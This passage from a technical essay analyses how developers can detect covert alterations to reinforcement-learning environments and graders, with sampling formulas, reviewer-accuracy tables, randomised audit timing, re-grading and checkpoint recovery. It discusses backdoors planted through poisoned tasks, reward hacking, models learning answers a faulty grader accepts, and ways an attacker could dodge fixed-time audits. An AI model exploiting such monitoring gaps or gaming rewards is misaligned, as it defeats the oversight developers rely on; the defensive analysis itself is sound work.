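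Reviewing 100 rollouts every second day takes the same amount of work as reviewing 50 a day, but the result is slightly worse on average, at about 230 altered rollouts. The result also varies more, because it depends on whether the change starts just before an audit day or just after one. Some reviews before admission are still worthwhile because they can find faults present from the start, which the table leaves out.

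Watching the average reward takes no extra work, but it would probably miss this change. Even if all 100 altered rollouts went from a reward of 0 to 1, the average would rise by only two percentage points, which looks like ordinary learning. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on simulated control tasks by corrupting some of the values passing between the environment and the training program. When the fault affected up to 10% of the values, a threshold on the learning curve caught at most 10% of runs, and comparing each run with ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%.

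Most of the policies they trained also performed normally afterwards, so many of these faults did little harm. But the backdoored models in the previous section performed normally on ordinary tasks too, so a good final score can't rule out a harmful change.

Accidental faults are often frequent enough for a small sample to find. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one case from the training of a coding model. The developers had blamed slow learning and crashes on their algorithm until they audited a sample of early rollouts and found that about 16% contained a failure of the sandbox (the isolated system where the model works). With d = 0.6, one day's 50 reviews would find a fault that common 99% of the time. Repairs brought the error rate below 2%. Even then, ordinary faults could be nearly as common as the altered rollouts in the hypothetical run, and a reviewer would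 have to tell the two apart.

### The chance of missing k altered rollouts

Suppose a reviewer samples a share s of all rollouts. An altered rollout exposes the change only if it is in the sample and the reviewer recognises it, which has probability sd. If each altered rollout has this chance independently of the others, the chance of missing the first k is

P(miss k) = (1 − sd)ᵏ

At 50 reviews a day, s = 1%, so each altered rollout has a chance sd = 0.006 of being caught. The chance of detecting the change by the 200th altered rollout is 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Raising that chance to 95% requires an s of about 2.5%, or 124 reviews a day. That is 1,240 reviews over the run, two and a half times the budget. The target of 200 altered rollouts is only a convenient choice. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor with 200 poisoned tasks, but those tasks produced 8,000 rollouts for each model.

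Setting the chance of a miss equal to δ and solving for k gives the limit K in the guarantee P(exposure ≤ K) ≥ 1 − δ:

K = ln δ / ln(1 − sd)

With δ = 5% and 50 reviews a day, K is 498, so the schedule just meets the target of at most 500 altered rollouts with 95% probability.

The formula doesn't depend on the 2% rate, so an attacker who alters only 0.2% of rollouts stays hidden ten times as long but gets no more altered rollouts past the reviewer before detection. At that lower rate, this run would contain 70 altered rollouts, and the reviewer would have a 34% chance of noticing. Spreading out an attack that needs a fixed number of altered rollouts therefore doesn't help the attacker, as long as the run is long enough and each altered rollout is as easy to recognise as before.

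*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for repeated audits of companies' data protection and recommends raising d before hiring more auditors. In the formula, doubling d has the same effect as doubling s, so the better choice is whichever costs less.

### How good the reviewer is

The value d = 0.6 is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it.

| d | Detection by the 200th altered rollout, 50 reviews a day | Detection by the end of the run, 50 reviews a day | Reviews a day for 95% by the 200th |
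|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87% | 99.9% | 75 |
| 0.9 | 84% | 99.8% | 83 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 98.5% | 124 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 88% | 248 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 50% | 744 |

A related benchmark gives a rough idea of how well language models can review transcripts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested them on 517 coding transcripts, about half of which contained reward hacks. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. F1 also penalises false alarms, so these scores can't be used directly as values of d. The models are from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Also, the hacks were carried out by the agent in the transcript, whereas a changed environment may leave fewer traces for a reviewer to find.

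A developer can estimate d by secretly adding rollouts known to be altered to the reviewer's sample. If the reviewer finds 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. Planning with the lower figure is safer and raises the requirement from 124 reviews a day to about 160. The estimate applies only to alterations like the planted ones.

The formula's independence assumption can fail because a reviewer who misses one altered rollout may miss all the others for the same reason. Suppose d = 0.6 means a 60% chance that the reviewer always recognises this kind of alteration and a 40% chance that they never do. The chance of detection by the 200th altered rollout then falls from 70% to 52%, and more sampling cannot raise it above 60%. A second reviewer who works differently, or an automatic check, would help more than a larger sample.

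Second, alterations may come in clusters. If the change affects whole groups of eight attempts at a task, the 100 altered rollouts a day form only about 12 groups. A reviewer who samples by group and reads about six groups a day has about a 12% chance of picking an altered one, compared with 45% under the original schedule. Drawing rollouts one at a time is better. The reviewer can still open other attempts at the same task for comparison, which Deshpande and colleagues found useful.

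The developer can also sample some kinds of rollout more heavily. Suppose 1,250 of each day's rollouts earn a reward of 1, including all 100 altered ones. If all 50 reviews go to rewarded rollouts, the daily chance of detection rises from 45% to about 91%, but there is no chance of detecting a change that makes correct work fail. If 40 reviews go to rewarded rollouts and 10 to the others, the chance of detection is 86% for the first kind of change and 15% for the second.

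### Fixed and random times

So far, the reviewer's sample has covered the whole day. If all 50 rollouts instead come from the same hour each morning, an attacker can restore the original exchange-rate file around that time, as with the Monday inspections described earlier. The chance of detection then falls to zero, however many rollouts the reviewer reads from that hour. A morning audit also misses accidental failures that occur only at other times, such as when a web service goes down for maintenance every night.

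Paxson, in *RFC 2330*, a 1998 framework for measuring internet performance, warns of both problems. The framework recommends leaving random gaps between measurements, with each gap calculated as

E = −ln(U) / λ

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, and λ is the average number of measurements per hour. With these gaps, the time since the last measurement doesn't help predict when the next will come. For events such as rollouts, Paxson describes a simpler equivalent, which is to select each one with the same fixed probability. If the training system saves every rollout, it can decide whether to select a rollout after it has finished, when the environment can no longer react to the selection.

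Timing is harder to hide when a check has to contact the environment. If a developer tests an environment every hour on the hour, the tests will never catch a change that is active from five past each hour until five to the next. If the developer runs the same number of tests at random times, each has an 83% chance of falling in the active period, and the chance that at least one of three does is 99.5%. But random gaps are sometimes long. At an average of one test an hour, a change that lasts 2.5 hours has an 8% chance of falling between two tests. Paxson suggests a variant with a maximum gap, but the next test becomes predictable as the maximum approaches.

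### Audits triggered by an update

A developer can also audit whenever a tracked part of the environment changes, such as the image digest, the lock file or the task release. If the change on day 4 came with a new lock file, 500 reviews of that day's rollouts would have a 99.8% chance of finding it. The developer could also run the new version separately until the audit finished, so that no altered rollouts reached training.

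Silent changes, such as a date trigger or a new grader on a supplier's server, don't trigger an update-based audit because the buyer's lock file and image digest stay the same. These audits are useful alongside daily sampling but can't replace it.

Hosted judge models have the same problem. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that fixed version names suggest a consistent model, so outsiders rarely check. The paper proposes repeatedly sending a very short prompt and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. This inexpensive test can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the reachable model services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

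### Re-running stored answers

A *stored answer* is a finished piece of work whose reward the developer recorded at the audit. An automatic check can send it to the live grader again and compare the new reward with the recorded one. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents repair failing online services, includes a simple version of this check. Every experiment repeats a scripted repair, which should score 1, and a run in which the agent does nothing, which should score 0. If a task's checks had drifted, these scores would be the first to change. Prime Intellect's "validate" command runs a similar pair.

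A computer can reliably detect a wrong reward, so these checks don't depend on a reviewer's judgement. If the change flips 2% of all rewards at random, 149 re-runs have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong reward. A human reviewer who notices a wrong reward 60% of the time (d = 0.6) would have to read 249 rollouts to have the same chance of catching one.

One correct answer per task isn't enough, because the grader may accept that answer and reject others. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that worked offline with a stored set of packages chosen to suit the reference solution. In a group of tasks selected for this risk, the grader rejected 6 of 15 other patches that the original benchmark had accepted. All six passed once the researchers added the missing packages. A developer should therefore store several correct answers, preferably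 from different models, along with plausible wrong ones.

A grader can also change the environment it runs in. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that reset a database, applied the reference solution to calculate the expected result, and left that solution's data in place, so when it scored the same attempt again, it started from a different database. The paper recommends scoring every finished attempt twice and requiring the same verdict, a check that needs no model or human.

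Grading stored answers doesn't test the part of the task in which the model reads files and runs commands. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran reference patches and empty patches through the graders of 580 coding tasks and found only one faulty task, in which the empty patch passed. But it warns that such controls "test the grader, not the agent's environment". For example, if an altered exchange-rate file contains instructions for the model, the stored answers may still get their usual rewards.

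Stored answers are harder to use with a judge model, whose scores vary from one run to the next. A developer who runs a standard statistical test once a day, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten days if the tests are independent. *Who Drifted* measured an extreme case, in which a common test ran again after every new score. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

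*Who Drifted* replaces that test with a running total that starts at 1. Each time the judge scores a stored answer, the method multiplies the total by a factor that averages 1 if the judge hasn't changed and tends to exceed 1 if it has. If the judge hasn't changed, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it. The full method tracks several scoring criteria at once, so it uses a higher threshold. People had already scored the stored answers, and their scores stay fixed, so only a change in the judge can change the gap between its scores and theirs. The method detected a real change of judge version in all 60 test runs.

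### Re-grading live rollouts on the frozen copy

The second automatic check uses the model's current work. When a rollout ends, the training system sends the patch to both the live grader and the frozen copy's grader and compares the rewards. Stored answers would probably miss a package that rewards only patches with a particular comment, but this check would expose it as soon as the model wrote that comment in a wrong patch. The check needs no reviewer, so a developer with enough computing power can re-grade all 5,000 rollouts a day.

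Some disagreements will be harmless. Ding and colleagues re-ran 1,929 stored evaluations of coding agents three times each and found that rebuilding the container images changed the majority verdict in 0.83% of cases. At that rate, the hypothetical run would have about 41 disagreements a day before any change, give or take 6. If all 100 altered rollouts had the wrong reward, the total would rise to about 140, an obvious increase. But a change that affected 0.1% of rollouts would add only five. A frozen copy should have a lower background rate because it uses the audited image, although single runs vary more than the majority verdict of three runs.

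Counting disagreements separately for each environment is also better. In the *Who Drifted* experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, while monitors for separate topics did.

A date trigger can fire in both copies, so their rewards still match. Stored answers can expose the trigger. Setting the frozen copy's clock to the audit date can also expose it, if the code can't find the real date another way.

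A second, separately written grader is another safeguard. *EnvOS* (Kadu, 2026) describes test environments designed to change while an agent is working. After each run, separate code rechecks the verdict using saved evidence. A fault in the original grader is then less likely to affect the second verdict, provided the evidence is sound.

Re-grading can also miss a change in what the model saw. Suppose the live environment gives the model an altered file, and the model writes a poor patch as a result. Both graders correctly give the patch 0. To find the cause, the developer has to repeat the model's commands in the frozen copy and compare the outputs. This works well for commands whose output is the same every time but raises false alarms for commands that print a time or a random number.

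Gou and Lu use a related comparison that they call a step ledger. One record, kept beside the environment, lists every action the environment received and every result it returned. A second, kept by the training program, lists what that program sent and received. Comparing the two exposed the injected fault in all 585 runs where the researchers tried it, and added a median of 3% to training time on one task. The comparison can detect values that changed on the way between the two programs, but not faults inside the environment, because those put the same wrong result in both records.

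### Sampling the current model

The model in training changes every day, and it may reach parts of the environment that earlier models rarely did. A developer might save time by reusing rollouts from the admission audit or by generating test rollouts with an older model, but those rollouts may rarely cover these parts.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the case in which the grader never changes. The set of wrong answers it accepts stays the same throughout training, but the model's chance of producing one does not. In a simplified model with one correct answer, one accepted wrong answer and one rejected answer, the relative growth of the accepted wrong answer is

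dz/dt = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

Here p_H is the probability of the accepted wrong answer, p_G is the probability of the correct one, p is their sum, and z is the logarithm of p_H/p_G. If the wrong answer is already more common than the correct one, training widens the gap.

They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and the wrong beginning. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

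No analysis of the rewards alone could reliably reveal this. Moya and colleagues prove it by comparing two hypothetical cases with the same grader, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training produces the same record in both, so any alarm based on that record is equally likely to go off in either case. Somebody has to check the answers by other means. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

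The error rate doesn't always rise during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often models received credit they hadn't earned. When GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, graded answers to medical questions, the rate among newly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

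A small sample of rollouts from the current model can therefore be more likely to expose a problem than a large sample from an older model. Suppose a malicious package changes the score of any patch that uses an unusual command. The model used for the audit writes such a patch in 0.1% of attempts, but by day 8 the model in training does so in 10%. With d = 0.6, reviewing 500 rollouts from the audit model has a 26% chance of exposing the package, while reviewing 50 from day 8 has a 95% chance.

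### Recovery

Suppose a reviewer finds an altered rollout at the end of day 6. The developer stops the run and must find out which rollouts the change affected and which weight updates used them. This is easy only if the training system recorded each rollout's image digest, environment and judge versions, time, model actions, outputs, reward, and the number of the update that used it. The developer can't tell from version records alone when a silent change began, so they also need the saved outputs and rewards.

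The first altered rollout that a reviewer recognises is rarely the first that occurred. A day when reviewers find none is also weak evidence that the environment was unchanged, since reviewers who check 50 rollouts miss an active 2% change 55% of the time. To date the change more accurately, the developer can re-grade the stored rollouts on the frozen copy, working backwards from the most recent. If the change was active only at certain hours, the developer has to re-grade them all, because a clean batch doesn't show that the earlier ones are clean.

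Holding rollouts briefly before training on them can keep some of the altered ones out. Suppose the run makes 20 weight updates a day, each using 250 rollouts. Holding every rollout for three updates delays its use by 3.6 hours and keeps 750 rollouts waiting at any time, about 15 of them altered. The delay is long enough to re-grade the waiting rollouts automatically and remove those with wrong rewards, but probably too short for daily human review.

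The delay has a drawback, because the model learns from work that an older version of itself produced. *DORA* (2026) found almost no loss of quality with rollouts up to three updates old. One-update-old rollouts passed slightly less often than fresh ones, 55.6% compared with 58.9%, but the gap vanished among tasks of equal difficulty. Hard tasks take longer to finish, so their rollouts are more likely to be old. Much longer delays are risky. In *GAC* (2026), training with ordinary GRPO got worse as rollouts aged and collapsed when they were 32 updates old, although a modified algorithm remained stable. In the hypothetical run, 32 updates would take about a day and a half.

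Long tasks may leave less room for a hold, because a rollout that takes two updates to finish is already two updates old when it enters the queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates ageing while a rollout runs from ageing while it waits in the queue. A hold adds only to the ageing in the queue.

If altered rollouts have already changed the weights, the developer has to return to a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the weights and training state) from before the first affected update. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) uses this rule to remove training data from language models. Its method finds the first update that used the unwanted data, loads the latest checkpoint from before that update, and repeats the logged training without the data. The result can exactly match a run that never included the data.

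Reinforcement learning doesn't allow such an exact repeat, because after the first affected update, every rollout comes from a model influenced by the altered rewards, even when the environment behaves normally. In the hypothetical run, days 4 to 6 contain 300 altered rollouts and 14,700 others. If the developer goes back to the end of day 3 and reuses the 14,700, the altered rewards can still affect the model indirectly. It is safer to discard all 15,000 and generate new ones, which takes another three days.

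Repairing the environment and continuing the run avoids repeating training steps. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that supervises training and can do this. In one run, the agents repaired the grader four times without going back to an earlier checkpoint. In a comparison on another task, the team repeated no steps, while a general-purpose agent went back four times, and 122 of its 273 training steps repeated earlier ones.

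Continuing the run is reasonable if the grader has only been rejecting some correct answers, because further training can make up for that. It is much riskier if the environment may have taught the model a backdoor.

The developer can go back only if a checkpoint from before the change still exists, and training systems often delete old checkpoints to save space. If a system keeps three days of checkpoints and a reviewer finds the change at the end of day 8, the oldest one left is from day 5, after the change began. At 50 reviews a day, an active change has a 5% chance of going unnoticed for five days, so the developer should keep checkpoints for more than five days.
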